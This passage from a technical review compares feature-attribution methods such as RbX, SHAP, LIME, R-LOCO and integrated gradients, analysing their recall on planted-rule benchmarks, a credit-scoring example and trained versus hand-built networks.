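| External risk estimate | 61 | 2.5 | 0.12 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Months since last credit inquiry | 0 | 0.58 | 0.084 | −0.23 | −0.15 |
| Months since oldest account opened | 149 | infinite | 0.018 | 0 | −0.08 |
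| Months since last delinquency | 3 | infinite | 0.0067 | 0 | 0 |
| Average months on file | 49 | infinite | 0.016 | 0 | 0 |
| Accounts with serious late payments | 1 | infinite | 0.0011 | 0 | 0 |

Lemhadri and colleagues also computed single-feature distances, which measure how far each feature must move on its own to leave the true closeness region rather than the polytope. All of them are infinite because no single change gives this applicant a good rating, but RbX finds two features that change the rating together. In this case, RbX's distances nearly match the changes the applicant needs. The tree's thresholds are 63.5 for the risk estimate and 0.5 for the months since the last inquiry, so values of 64 and 1 would earn a good rating.

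SHAP gives the age of the oldest account a score of 0 with one baseline and −0.08 with the other, so its result depends on the baseline. The RbX result depends on the closeness region. Raising the age above 253 months would lift the probability of a good rating from 0.19 to 0.35, but the rating would still be bad. Because the user asked about the decision, RbX gives the feature an infinite distance. If the closeness region were instead set by a tolerance of 0.1 around the probability, changing this feature alone would be enough to leave the region.

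RbX appears to miss one feature that affects the decision. According to the published tree, the applicant would also get a good rating if the risk estimate rose above 72.5 and the last delinquency were more than 21.5 months ago. Neither change is enough by itself, so the delinquency feature belongs to a minimal group of changes that alters the prediction and, by the duality described earlier, to a minimal sufficient set. Yet its escape distance is infinite, probably because of the discarding step. Context points that get a good rating this way have a risk estimate of at least 72.5 when they reach the edge, which is beyond the side of the polytope at 63.5, so RbX would discard them before estimating a gradient there. The closeness region includes everything up to the edge in both directions, so it covers this route too, although one could argue that the route is less local because it is longer.

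LIME gives all six features a nonzero score. It ranked an unused feature above a used one in a reported 46 of 1,000 runs, but that count may be too high, because Lemhadri and colleagues count six features as used and the printed tree contains only five. The missing feature, the number of accounts with serious late payments, has the lowest LIME score of the six, so it is the easiest to outrank.

Lemhadri and colleagues repeated the exercise with a boosted ensemble, a model that adds up many small trees. The single-feature distances were again all infinite, while RbX gave finite distances to all six listed features. When RbX's distances were measured in standard deviations, the age of the oldest account ranked first of the six and the risk estimate fifth, whereas LIME ranked the risk estimate and the last inquiry joint first. There is no known right answer for this model, so the example doesn't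 show which method is better.

### The recovery test

The main evidence for RbX's detection power is a test on the four planted rules of Chen and colleagues. Lemhadri and colleagues used RbX, LIME, SHAP, a finite-difference gradient and single-feature distances to explain 1,000 target points for both the exact formulas and the nearest-neighbour models. RbX had 1,000 context points, and its closeness region included every predicted probability on the same side of 0.5 as the target's. SHAP used the origin as its baseline.

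RbX had the highest recall for every rule and both models, and its recall was perfect for every rule except feature switching. The paper plots these results but doesn't give exact figures.

A perfect score here is weaker evidence than it might seem, because under the first three rules only planted features can have a finite distance, and the test supplies the right number of features to select. RbX therefore scores 100% whenever every planted feature has a finite distance, however long, and the order of the features doesn't affect the score.

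With the nonlinear additive rule, the benchmark can count a feature as found even when its escape distance is very long. For example, at a target with x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0.5 and x3 = x4 = 0, the sine term makes the prediction nearly certain, and the nearest edge is close to x1 = 0.01. With RbX's step size and jitter, a cut there gives x1 an escape distance of about 0.5 standard deviations, x2 about 8, and x3 and x4 about 16. The benchmark would count all four features as found, although no real record is 16 standard deviations from the average.

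The comparison with gradients also depends on the rule. For the exact XOR and orange-skin formulas, every planted feature has a nonzero slope at almost every target, so a gradient should find nearly all of them too. Lemhadri and colleagues explain that gradients did badly on the nonlinear additive rule because the predictions across whole neighbourhoods are numerically equal to 1. But the rule computes the probability from a number, s, whose slopes are zero only at isolated points, so a gradient of s would find all four features almost everywhere.

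RbX still has an advantage because its closeness region is the same whether the model returns s or the probability, which exceeds ½ exactly when s exceeds 0. A user with only query access often can't choose which of the two the model returns. The nearest-neighbour model is also a fairer test of this advantage, because its output changes in jumps and has no useful slope on either scale.

Feature switching is the only one of the four rules that tests ranking, because the model uses nine features and only five count as relevant at each target. RbX was imperfect on this rule but did better than the other methods. The labelling mistake described earlier makes this result harder to interpret.

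### How RbX can miss a feature

Lemhadri and colleagues prove sparsity but not detection power, and they leave mathematical guarantees about the polytope to future work. A general proof would be difficult because the features RbX finds can depend on the context points. For example, function (b) outputs 1 if x1 or x2 is positive, and at (1, 1) RbX finds one or both features depending on the context points.

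Suppose the nearest edge point is (−0.3, 0). A small step in x2 changes the output there, but one in x1 does not, because x1 stays negative. The gradient therefore points along x2 only, and the cut keeps inputs with positive x2. Every other edge point has x2 at zero or below, so RbX discards them all and stops. It gives x2 an escape distance of 1 and x1 an infinite one, although the two features play identical roles.

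If the nearest edge point is instead close to (0, 0), steps in either feature change the output, so the cut slopes and both features get a distance of about 2. With only two features and 100 evenly spread context points, at least one line to the target almost always passes close enough to the corner. When there are many features, the irrelevant ones also add to the distance from the target, so they can make another edge point the nearest and cause RbX to miss x1.

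RbX handles rare outcomes better than SHAP in this example because its distances depend on where the edge is, not on how many people are beyond it. But it needs at least one context point whose prediction is far from the one being explained. If the bank refused every customer in the context set, RbX would make no cuts and give every feature an infinite distance.

Bisection can also overlook an edge. Suppose the line from the target to a context point leaves the closeness region 20% of the way along, re-enters at 40% and leaves again at 80%. The midpoint is inside the region, so the search moves outwards and finds the edge at 80%. The nonlinear additive rule has many such crossings because of its sine term. Searches towards other context points may find the nearer edge, but they aren't guaranteed to.

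Because RbX defines closeness by predictions, the region can also reach far from the target. If an applicant has an extremely low predicted risk, the nearest refusal may be several standard deviations away, and RbX measures gradients at that distant edge. The features that matter there may differ from those that matter for small changes to this applicant. A narrower tolerance brings the edge closer, but the user has to know to set one.

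As a safeguard, Lemhadri and colleagues suggest defining a trustworthy region of plausible inputs and setting an escape distance to infinity if the path leaves that region before it leaves the target's polytope. In their example, a model predicts whether homes in a Boston neighbourhood have a median value below $20,000, and raising the crime rate can move the target out of its polytope. No neighbourhood with a similar number of rooms combines a far prediction with a high crime rate, so a strict enough plausibility threshold makes that distance infinite. The safeguard avoids explanations based on unrealistic inputs, but an infinite distance then no longer implies that the model ignores the feature.

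### Would RbX credit the inactive formula?

No published work tests RbX on function (c), where x6 determines whether the output is x1 + x2 or x3 + x4, but we can reason from the algorithm. We assume the same target as before, a tolerance of 0.5, and evenly spread context points.

Where x6 is negative, predictions leave the closeness region when x1 + x2 falls below 0.5 or rises above 1.5. A cut at either threshold gives x1 and x2 an escape distance of 0.5 and doesn't involve x3 or x4. Other context points reach the edge of the region at x6 = 0, where the output drops from about 1 to about −1. There, x6 dominates the gradient and also gets an escape distance of about 0.5.

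However, some of the ten jittered copies at x6 = 0 land on the positive side, where the model uses x3 + x4. These copies give x3 and x4 small nonzero gradients, so their escape distances are finite, at roughly 17, although both features only range from −1 to 1. RbX would therefore give these inactive features some credit, but rank them far below x1, x2 and x6. The unused x5 would have an infinite distance. This ranking is better than SHAP's, which can put an inactive feature above an active one, and unlike the gradient, it includes the switch, x6.

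The result depends on the tolerance. With a tolerance of 2.5, flipping x6 alone no longer moves the point out of the closeness region, but combining a positive x6 with x3 + x4 below −1.5 does. If RbX cut there, x3 and x4 would get a distance of 0.5, while x1 and x2 would have to fall by 2.5. This wide tolerance makes the inactive formula count as local, just as SHAP's background does. By Amoukou and Brunel's standard, crediting x3 and x4 would be an error.

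### Integrated gradients

Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, also look beyond the slope at the target. The method adds up slopes along a straight line from a baseline b to the target x. The score of feature i is

(xi − bi) · ∫ ∂f/∂xi (b + t(x − b)) dt

where t runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the target. For a smooth model, the scores add up to f(x) − f(b), and unused features score zero.

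Lemhadri and colleagues object that this approach detects only features whose slopes are nonzero somewhere along that line, while the model may depend on other features elsewhere near the target. For example, in function (a), the baseline (1, 1) gives both features a score of −0.5, but with the baseline (1, 0), x2 is zero along the whole line, so both features score zero.

Jumps cause a different problem for integrated gradients, because the slope is zero on either side of a jump and undefined at it. In (b), both features score zero for any baseline. In (c), with x6 at 0.5 in the baseline and every other feature at 0, x1 and x2 each score 0.25, x3 and x4 each score −0.25, and the switch scores zero. RbX's finite differences can detect such jumps because they compare outputs on either side. RbX has less of an advantage on smooth neural networks, which suit integrated gradients much better.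 Integrated gradients also need far fewer evaluations there when the network's gradients are available.

### Later region methods

*Interpretable Regional Descriptors* (Dandl, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2023), the most direct successor to RbX, replaces the polytope with a box. Like RbX, it defines a region by how close the predictions are, but it searches for the largest box around the target in which every prediction remains close. A box gives one interval per feature, which Dandl and colleagues consider easier to interpret than a polytope. In their example, a bank rates a 22-year-old woman who wants to borrow €4,000 a moderate risk. Changing only her age, to anything from 19 to 75, would not alter the rating, but the box allows other features to change too and limits her age to between 19 and 22. Like RbX, the box can therefore reveal a feature that a test changing one feature at a time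 misses.

Dandl and colleagues also prove a form of detection power. If every prediction in the box is in the closeness region, the box must restrict every locally relevant feature to less than its full range. But they define a feature as relevant only if changing it alone can take the prediction out of that region, so the guarantee doesn't cover features that matter only in combination.

In function (a), with both features between −1 and 1, a box that keeps x1 between −0.5 and 0.5 and leaves x2 unrestricted is as large as any other valid box, so the method could return it and miss x2. In function (b), the largest box restricts one feature to positive values and leaves the other unrestricted, so the method always misses one of the two. RbX finds both features in (a) and can find both in (b).

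The matching guarantee for unused features requires a maximal box, one that can't be extended without including a point whose prediction is far from the target point's. In tests on six datasets with four kinds of model, only 35% to 45% of boxes were maximal, even after a refinement step that took about 57,000 extra queries on average. RbX's guarantee of sparsity doesn't depend on how well its polytope fits.

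The more recent *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) uses regions to describe a model's behaviour across the data instead of around one target. Its method learns an input region and an output region together, so that inputs inside the first usually produce outputs in the second and inputs outside it usually do not. The user doesn't set the closeness region, and the model must be differentiable. The method also favours descriptions that use few features, so it isn't designed to find every influential one.

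*ABLE*, like RbX, samples the model at its decision boundary. It adds noise to the target, changes each noisy copy just enough to flip the prediction, and then changes it back, which gives a pair of points on either side of the boundary. It fits a single logistic regression to these pairs, so its explanation has one flat boundary where RbX can have many. One flat boundary could not represent the four-sided region in function (a), and if the pairs were spread evenly around the target, the coefficients of both features would cancel to zero. Its local models had the highest fidelity in 16 of 18 combinations of dataset and network, but the comparison covered LIME and its variants, not RbX.

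No one appears to have published an independent test of RbX by December 2026, although a thesis or code repository could contain one. The only recall results are those from the original paper.

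## Does computing importance within groups of similar inputs work better?

RbX builds a new region around every target point. Regional explanations instead divide all inputs into groups once, measure each feature's importance within each group, and give every member of a group the same scores. A refused applicant would therefore learn which features matter for a whole group of applicants whom the model treats similarly.

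The main example is R-LOCO, which Amoukou and Brunel presented at NeurIPS 2025. They designed it to avoid the leak between regimes that they had found in SHAP.

### Importance as added error

R-LOCO builds on leave-one-covariate-out importance, or LOCO ("covariate" is a statistician's word for a feature). An early source, *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression* (2016), has both a local and a global version. Verdinelli and Wasserman (2023), in *Feature Importance*, define the global version as

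ψj = E[(Y − μ₋j(X))²] − E[(Y − μ(X))²]

Here Y is the outcome, μ(X) is the best prediction from all the features, and μ₋j(X) is the best prediction without feature j. The score is how much the prediction error increases when feature j is left out. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider this clear meaning an advantage over Shapley values, and ask how anyone should interpret a Shapley value of 7.2.

LOCO's main weakness is correlation. If the outcome is a weighted sum of the features, feature j scores

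ψj = βj² · E[(Xj − νj)²]

where βj is the feature's weight and νj is the best prediction of Xj from the other features. A feature that the others predict perfectly scores zero, however large its weight. In Raskutti and colleagues' example of a model that averages two features that are always equal, both would score zero, because either can replace the other. *Inference on Variable Importance for Treatment Effect Heterogeneity* (2025) gives the same warning about perfectly correlated variables. Verdinelli and Wasserman suggest dividing the score by its second factor, which leaves βj² for a linear model, but this doesn't work when that factor is zero.

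### How R-LOCO works

R-LOCO has five steps:

1. Fit one model that uses all the features, and one more for each feature that leaves it out.
2. For every record, calculate how much each omission increases the error. This gives each record a list with one number per feature.
3. Cluster the records by these lists instead of by their feature values.
4. Average the lists within each cluster.
5. Assign a new input to the cluster whose records have the most similar feature values, and report that cluster's averages.

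For models that output numbers, Amoukou and Brunel use the squared error divided by the variance of the output. A score of 0.2 for income means that, within the group, leaving income out increases the squared error by 20% of that variance. For a yes-or-no classifier, the score can be the drop in accuracy.

The published rule for step 5 adds up the distances from a new input to a cluster's records instead of averaging them. Taken literally, it would assign most new inputs to the smallest cluster, so an implementation should use the average.

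R-LOCO needs only a fixed table of inputs and outputs, so someone who can't query a bank's model could apply it to a record of the bank's past decisions. However, the models in step 1 only approximate the bank's model. If one of them does not use a feature that the bank's model uses, R-LOCO will miss that feature too.

### R-LOCO on the three small functions

If the stand-ins are exact and the features are independent, the added error for feature j at a point x is

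Δj(x) = (f(x) − E[f(X) | X₋j = x₋j])²

This is the squared difference between the output and its average when feature j varies and the other features stay fixed. It is zero whenever changing feature j alone has no effect. Squaring prevents positive and negative effects from canceling when R-LOCO averages them over a group.

The table shows the scores when every feature is evenly spread between −1 and 1. The scores use squared error without dividing by the variance. The groups are the four quadrants in (b) and the two regimes in (c).

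| Function and target | Features | LOCO over all inputs | R-LOCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) x1·x2 at (0, 0) | x1, x2 | 0.11 | above 0, smaller in finer groups |
| (b) x1 or x2 positive, at (1, 1) | x1, x2 | 0.125 | 0 |
| (c) two regimes, x6 = −0.5 | x1, x2 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| | x3, x4 | 0.17 | 0 |
| | x5 | 0 | 0 |
| | x6 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

In (c), R-LOCO finds both active features and the switch, and assigns no importance to the inactive formula or the unused x5. The features it finds are exactly those in minimal sufficient sets at this target. It also finds both features in (a), because the target's group includes points where the product isn't zero. The gradient, LIME and SHAP with a marginal average all fail in (a).

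In (b), grouping makes the result worse. Where both features are positive, changing either one alone has no effect, so every record in that quadrant has a list of zeros. Clustering puts these records together, and R-LOCO assigns no importance to either feature, although LOCO over all inputs finds both. With only two clusters, the best split would merge the quadrant with one neighbour, and R-LOCO would find only one feature.

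The groups in (c) can also be too narrow. Amoukou and Brunel look for clusters whose members have nearly identical lists, but within the first regime the added error for x1 is x1², which ranges from 0 to 1. Clusters with so little variation would have to separate records with small x1 from those with large x1. An applicant with x1 close to zero would then get a score close to zero for x1, the same problem SHAP has with features at their average value. As with LIME's kernel width, the groups need to be narrow enough to avoid mixing regimes but wide enough to avoid losing features.

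### What the theorem guarantees

Theorem 4.1 concerns models that apply a separate linear formula in each of several box-shaped regions. If a cluster lies entirely inside one region, its R-LOCO scores depend only on that region's formula.

The proof uses the fact that every record in the cluster gets its output from the region's formula. Leaving out feature j means averaging the output over other values of j. If j doesn't help define the region, changing its value keeps the record inside the region, so the outputs with and without j both come from the same formula.

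That argument doesn't cover features that help define a region. In (c), the added error for the switch x6 is ¼(x1 + x2 − x3 − x4)², which depends on both formulas. If the second formula were 10(x3 + x4), the switch's score in the first regime would rise from 0.33 to 16.8, while x1 and x2 would stay at 0.33. This is reasonable, since a switch matters more when the formulas it selects between differ more, but it means the theorem's wording is too broad.

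Amoukou and Brunel also analyse clusters that mix regions, and find that the error grows in proportion to the share of misplaced records. If a tenth of the first regime's group in (c) came from the second regime, x3 would score 0.033 instead of 0 and x1 would score 0.3 instead of 0.33, so R-LOCO would still rank the features correctly.

They give one function whose regimes clustering can't find. It outputs x2 when x1 is positive or zero and −x2 when x1 is negative. If either feature is left out, the best prediction is zero, so the error increases by x2² in both regimes. They propose adding the signed differences f − f₋j to each record's list to tell the regimes apart.

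That remedy doesn't work if x2 is evenly spread between −1 and 1. The points (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5) are in different regimes, but both have an output of 0.5, so their extended lists are identical too. No feature is missed as a result, because both features get a score of 0.33 whether the two regimes are separate or merged.

### The recall test

Amoukou and Brunel tested R-LOCO on three functions of independent features, each evenly spread between −1 and 1:

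- **Function 1** is function (c).
- **Function 2** has ten features. It outputs x1 + x2² + √|x3| when x10 is negative or zero, and x4 + x5² + √|x6| otherwise.
- **Function 3** also has ten features and adds two switching parts. The first is 3√3·x1·x2 or √3·x4·x5, depending on the sign of x3. The second is 3·x6·x7 or x9·x10, depending on the sign of x8.

They left the switches out of the scoring and gave each method the true number of active features (2, 3 or 4). The first six rows below give the published average recall over 50 runs, and the last two follow from the functions.

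| Method | Function 1 | Function 2 | Function 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO, given the true groups | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| R-LOCO | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| R-LOCO, clustering by feature values | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| LIME | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.44 |
| LOCO over all inputs | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Random picking | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Exact gradient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

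R-LOCO clearly beats LIME, SHAP and LOCO on the first two functions. Its lead is smaller on the third, where its score is only about a third of the way from random picking to a perfect score. It scores 0.94 with the true groups, which suggests that most of the shortfall comes from the clustering. Switching to K-means with 2, 4, 8 or 20 clusters didn't help much, giving scores between 0.57 and 0.64 on this function.

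Clustering by added error instead of by feature values improved recall by 0.08, 0.12 and 0.02. For function 1, Amoukou and Brunel fitted small decision trees to predict which cluster a record belonged to. The tree for R-LOCO's clusters split first on the sign of x6, while the tree for the clusters based on feature values split first on x5, which the function never uses.

The published results don't include a gradient baseline, which would have outperformed the methods tested. In all three functions, the slope is nonzero at almost every point for active features and exactly zero for inactive ones. Finite differences could therefore find the active features with only two queries per feature. The test shows that R-LOCO can recover most of what the gradient would find, and can do so without querying the model, which is useful to someone who has only a table of decisions. It doesn't show that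 R-LOCO finds features that simpler methods miss.

Leaving out the switches also removes the features on which R-LOCO has the biggest advantage over the gradient, which gives every switch a score of zero. With exact stand-ins and the true groups, R-LOCO would score the switch in function 2 at 0.24, below x1 (0.33) but well above x2 (0.09) and x3 (0.06). Counting the switches as relevant would have given stronger evidence for the method.

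### SHAP's score is too low

On all three functions, SHAP's reported recall is at most 0.01 higher than that of random picking. This is hard to reconcile with SHAP's exact scores. In function 1, SHAP gives each active feature ¾ of its value and each inactive feature ¼, so active features should usually rank first.

The expected recall follows from comparing 3|x1| and 3|x2| with |x3| and |x4|. Both active features outrank both inactive ones with probability 11/18, and both inactive ones outrank both active ones with probability 1/54. In the remaining 20/54 of cases, one of each reaches the top two. The recall is therefore

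11/18 + ½ · 20/54 = 43/54 ≈ 0.80

The published figure is 0.41. The same kind of calculation gives about 0.75 for function 2, where the published figure is 0.30, and about 0.74 for function 3, where it is 0.44.

Leaving x6 in the ranking wouldn't explain the gap. Even if x6 took one of the two places at every target, an active feature would hold the other place 94% of the time, so recall would be at least 0.47. The extra unused features that Amoukou and Brunel added in some settings wouldn't explain it either, because exact SHAP scores them zero. Approximation error is also an unlikely cause, since they used the exact explainer from the SHAP software, according to the appendix on experimental details. The appendix on LIME's limitations doesn't address the gap.

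LIME's published recall of 0.53, by contrast, is close to what theory predicts. LIME's default binning gives active and inactive features in function 1 roughly the same coefficients, so recall should be about 0.5.

The cause of SHAP's low score is therefore unknown. The paper's text gives the recall of SHAP and LIME as 30% to 66%, but the highest figure for either method in its table is 53%, so the text and table may come from different versions of the experiment. Until someone reruns the test, it is safest to assume that R-LOCO beats SHAP by about 0.17 on function 1, instead of the published 0.56, and by about 0.11 on function 2. On function 3, SHAP's expected recall of 0.74 is higher than R-LOCO's 0.67, which would reverse the published order.

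### Diabetes and house prices

Amoukou and Brunel also explained XGBoost models, a kind of boosted ensemble, on datasets of diabetes and California house prices. The relevant features in these datasets are unknown, so they set each method's top-ranked features to zero and measured how much the model's error changed. They did the same for the lowest-ranked features, where a smaller change is better.

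On the diabetes data, R-LOCO did better than every other method. On the housing data, it was best with up to three of the top features masked, and a tree-based regional method by Laberge and colleagues (described below) was slightly better with more masked. R-LOCO was better at identifying unimportant features. Clustering SHAP scores and averaging them within each cluster did no better than ordinary SHAP on the diabetes data.

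This test suits R-LOCO because both the test and R-LOCO's score measure added error. SHAP explains a prediction whether or not it is accurate, so a feature that pushes the prediction further from the truth can rank highly even though masking it lowers the error. Zero is also an odd replacement value for some features. For example, setting latitude to zero would put a Californian house on the equator, unless the data were standardised first.

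R-LOCO does most of its computing in advance. On the housing data, it took 33.5 seconds to prepare and 0.03 seconds to produce the explanations, while SHAP took 20.7 seconds in total. R-LOCO therefore saves time only if the user needs many explanations from the same groups.

### Regions where explanation methods agree

In *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Regional Explanations*, Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2024) instead look for regions of the input space where several explanation methods give the same answer.

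Their approach starts with functional decomposition, which writes the model as a sum of terms. Some terms depend on one feature, and others, called interactions, depend on several. Partial dependence includes only a feature's own term. SHAP adds an equal share of each interaction the feature takes part in. Permutation importance, which replaces a feature's value with values from other records and measures the effect on the output, counts each of those interactions in full. The three methods agree when the model has no interactions.

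Laberge and colleagues illustrate the disagreement with a model that outputs x0 if x1 is positive or zero and x2 otherwise. With features evenly spread between −1 and 1, partial dependence gives the switch x1 an importance of 0, SHAP gives it 0.04 and permutation gives it 0.17. Their method, the FD-Tree, is a decision tree that repeatedly splits the inputs where a split most reduces the interactions between features. In a simulation with this model, it split at x1 = 0.02, almost exactly at the 0 where the formula changes, and the three methods then largely agreed within each region.

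On function (c), a perfect tree would split at x6 = 0. For a target with negative x6, every method would then credit only x1 and x2. The switch, x6, would get zero because it doesn't change the formula within the region, but the user could still see it in the region's description, "x6 ≤ 0". An explanation that uses an FD-Tree is therefore complete only if it includes the path through the tree. R-LOCO would also give the switch zero if the user refitted its models within each cluster. Amoukou and Brunel found that refitting made little difference to performance, but they left the switches out of their scoring.

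Laberge and colleagues fitted 540 trees to random forests and boosted ensembles on six datasets. The trees reduced disagreement more than either random splits or ordinary decision trees fitted to the model's output. These comparisons were necessary because outputs vary less in any small region, which makes all the scores smaller and closer together.

For a model trained on one of the datasets, which covers hourly bike rentals, partial dependence gave "working day" no importance, although permutation importance ranked it second and SHAP ranked it fourth. Every tree for this dataset split on it first. Demand peaks at rush hour on working days and in the afternoon on other days, so the feature matters mainly because it changes the effect of the hour.

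But the methods can agree and still miss a feature. In function (b), a single split at x1 = 0 removes the interaction. The target (1, 1) falls in the region where x1 is positive and the output is always 1, so all the methods agree that no feature matters there. The path through the tree includes x1 but not x2. In the bank example, the applicant would learn about the high debts but not the short credit history.

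*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) extends the approach to disagreements that arise from correlated features and to groups of features. On the bike data, 26% to 30% of the disagreement between partial dependence and the curves for individual records remained after one split, depending on the model. After three levels of splits, 3% to 4% remained.

Herbinger and colleagues note that regions work best when a feature's effect changes abruptly, and that smooth changes may require many regions. In function (a), which changes smoothly, partial dependence over all inputs gives x1 an importance of 0 and permutation gives it 0.11. Splitting the inputs into four quadrants changes these to 0.021 and 0.028. The effects no longer cancel out and both methods now detect x1, but they still don't quite agree, and further splits would make the regions harder to describe.

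### Local error without groups

*Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (Bladen, Cutler and colleagues, 2024) introduces CLIQUE, which also measures importance as added error, but for each record separately. CLIQUE replaces the record's value for one feature with a range of values from the data (25 in the paper's simulations) and averages the change in error of a model trained without that record.

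Bladen and colleagues prove that CLIQUE gives a feature a score of zero if changing it doesn't alter the prediction for that record. They treat this as a strength, and it does help avoid false alarms. In their first simulation, the outcome is 1 if two features are both above −⅓ and 0 otherwise. When the second feature is below −⅓, the first can't change the outcome, and CLIQUE correctly gives it a score near zero. LIME doesn't distinguish these cases from those where the first feature can change the outcome.

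But when both features are below −⅓, as they are for a ninth of the inputs, changing either one alone can't change the outcome, so both score close to zero. This case is function (b) with the outputs reversed. CLIQUE essentially applies the single-change test, so it misses features that matter only in combination.

Comparing predictions with real outcomes can also hide a feature that affects the prediction on its own. If the original prediction was wrong, some replacement values may reduce the error as much as others increase it. This wouldn't happen if the same model made every prediction and its own output were used as the outcome, because the original error would be zero and no replacement could reduce it.

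*Feature Importance via Sets of Locally Performant Linear Models* goes back to using one region per target. Its method, ℓ-MCR, finds a neighbourhood where the data or the model behaves consistently, then measures how much a set of nearly optimal models depends on each feature there. In (b), the output would again be constant in a stable neighbourhood of (1, 1), so choosing neighbourhoods for their stability could hide both features.

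*Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping* combines features instead of dividing inputs, which suits (b) better. If x1 and x2 count as a single feature, leaving out the pair changes the best prediction at (1, 1) from 1 to ¾, so the pair gets an added error of 0.06, while each feature alone gets zero. The user would still have to test x1 and x2 separately to find out whether both matter or only one.

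## Do the results carry over to trained models and correlated features?

Nearly all the recall tests so far used independently drawn features, and several applied the attribution methods to a written formula instead of a trained model. A bank's model is trained on data from past borrowers, whose age, income and length of credit history tend to rise together. Besides ignoring a planted feature or fitting noise, a model trained on correlated features can rely on a correlated substitute. A faithful explanation will then look wrong when compared with the rule that generated the data.

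In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) found this problem in an earlier benchmark of dog and bird images. The background always matched the animal, and the benchmark's designers treated the background as the only correct explanation. But Zhou and colleagues found that a network trained on the images was also highly accurate when shown only the animal, so an explanation that highlighted the animal could have been right.

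### What a trained network adds to a simple rule

Noise can lower recall even when the rule is linear. In *AGOP-IxG*, Katakam (2026) generated datasets of 5,000 records with 20 features and three classes. Each class's score depends on a few planted features plus a little random noise, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. The linear rule uses weighted sums of five planted features, the sparse rule combines five through sines, squares and products, and the interaction rule uses six, mostly in products.

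Katakam trained a network on each dataset and compared each method's top five or six features with the correct ones. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct features in that list, then the percentage of all attribution that went to noise features.

| Rule | AGOP-IxG | SHAP | LIME | Gradient times input | Random picking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 89.5 / 6.6 | 80.1 / 16.0 | 91.5 / 17.2 | 64.3 / 29.9 | 25 |
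| Sparse | 51.4 / 24.4 | 51.5 / 40.9 | 42.3 / 61.9 | 44.0 / 46.1 | 25 |
| Interaction | 52.1 / 40.2 | 47.8 / 49.6 | 36.7 / 62.9 | 46.7 / 53.6 | 30 |

If we applied exact SHAP with a marginal average to the linear rule itself, every noise feature would score zero and recall would be 100%. On the trained network, recall was 80.1%. A planted feature close to its average value gets a small SHAP score, and because noise features get nonzero scores on the trained network, some of them outrank it.

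Much of the attribution given to noise features probably reflects how the network behaves. Gradient times input uses the network's exact slopes, and it gave 29.9% of its attribution to noise features, so the output did change with them. For the sparse and interaction rules, Katakam reports that the networks predicted every training label correctly, including those that random noise had changed. A network can only do that by memorising some of the label noise, and it may use the noise features to tell those records apart.

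The lower scores on the sparse and interaction rules are harder to interpret. The correct answer for each target appears to come from the winning class's formula alone, and in the sparse rule each formula uses only two or three of the five planted features. The correct top five therefore includes two or three features with a true score of zero. A method that ranked the relevant features first and filled the remaining places at random would score only 50% to 65%, so SHAP may have missed few relevant features despite scoring 51.5%. LIME still did clearly worse than SHAP on both rules.

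Katakam's method, AGOP-IxG, reduces the credit given to noise features by filtering the gradient at the target. The filter keeps the directions in which the network's output often changes across the training data and removes the rest. This brings the explanation closer to the rule, but if the network uses a noise feature at this target, the filter can hide it.

### When a written network is the harder test

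Training doesn't always make features harder to find. In *XAI-Units*, Lee, Wong and colleagues (2025) hand-built small networks that each carry out one kind of reasoning, then trained ordinary networks on the same data. They computed the correct scores by replacing inputs with reference values. The table gives the mean squared error of each method's scores, so lower is better.

| Behaviour | Network | Integrated gradients | Shapley sampling | KernelSHAP | LIME |
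|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | written | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| | trained | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.001 |
| Interaction | written | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.128 | 0.099 |
| | trained | 0.084 | 0.074 | 0.131 | 0.104 |
| Cancellation | written | 0.175 | 0.055 | 0.470 | 0.179 |
| | trained | 0.060 | 0.068 | 0.574 | 0.253 |

In the cancellation test, one feature can switch off the effect of another. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient's normal temperature, which usually suggests low risk but means little if the patient has just taken a drug that lowers fever. In the written network, a cancelling feature pushes a hidden unit into the range where its slope is zero. Gradient-based methods then give zero to both features, although both affect the reasoning. The trained networks had less of this problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that training spreads the cancellation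 over several units, whose slopes don't all become zero at the same time.

Shapley sampling handled cancellation much better because it tries many combinations of features. KernelSHAP's error on the written network was more than eight times as large, but both methods estimate the same kind of value, so most of that gap is probably estimation error.

Another test concerns features whose value is zero, such as the heart rate of a patient whose heart has stopped. Gradient times input always scores such a feature zero because it multiplies the slope by the value. Its error was 11.9 on the written network, where integrated gradients and Shapley sampling had no error.

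These errors measure the size of the scores, so they don't convert directly into recall. A method can find every feature but score some of them too high.

### Forcing a model to use a planted feature

Testers can also check a trained model by deleting its top-ranked features and seeing how much the prediction changes. Zhou and colleagues point out that this fails on functions like (b), because whichever feature the tester deletes first appears useless.

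They solve this by changing the training data so that an accurate model has to use the planted feature. They take photographs of two similar bird species, relabel each one at random, and then alter part of every image with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark. The bird no longer contains any information about the label, so a network that ignored the watermark would be right half the time on average. It would have less than a one in 10^40 chance of reaching 95% accuracy on the 200 test images.

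Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image networks in this way with five kinds of alteration, including blurring and a shift in colour. About 70% of the networks exceeded 95% accuracy. For these, nearly all the attribution should fall inside the altered area, but no method consistently placed it there. SHAP did best, with an average of 69% of its attribution inside areas that covered 40% of the image, compared with the 40% expected from random attribution.

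The methods did worse when the prediction depended on something missing. If a network classifies an image as negative because it has no watermark, the correct explanation is the empty area where the watermark would have been. LIME can hide a watermark that is present and measure how the prediction changes, but it can't easily add a missing one. SHAP with watermarks was the only case in which making an alteration more visible consistently raised its share of the attribution. This is a weakness in practice because developers most need help with artifacts that are hard to see.

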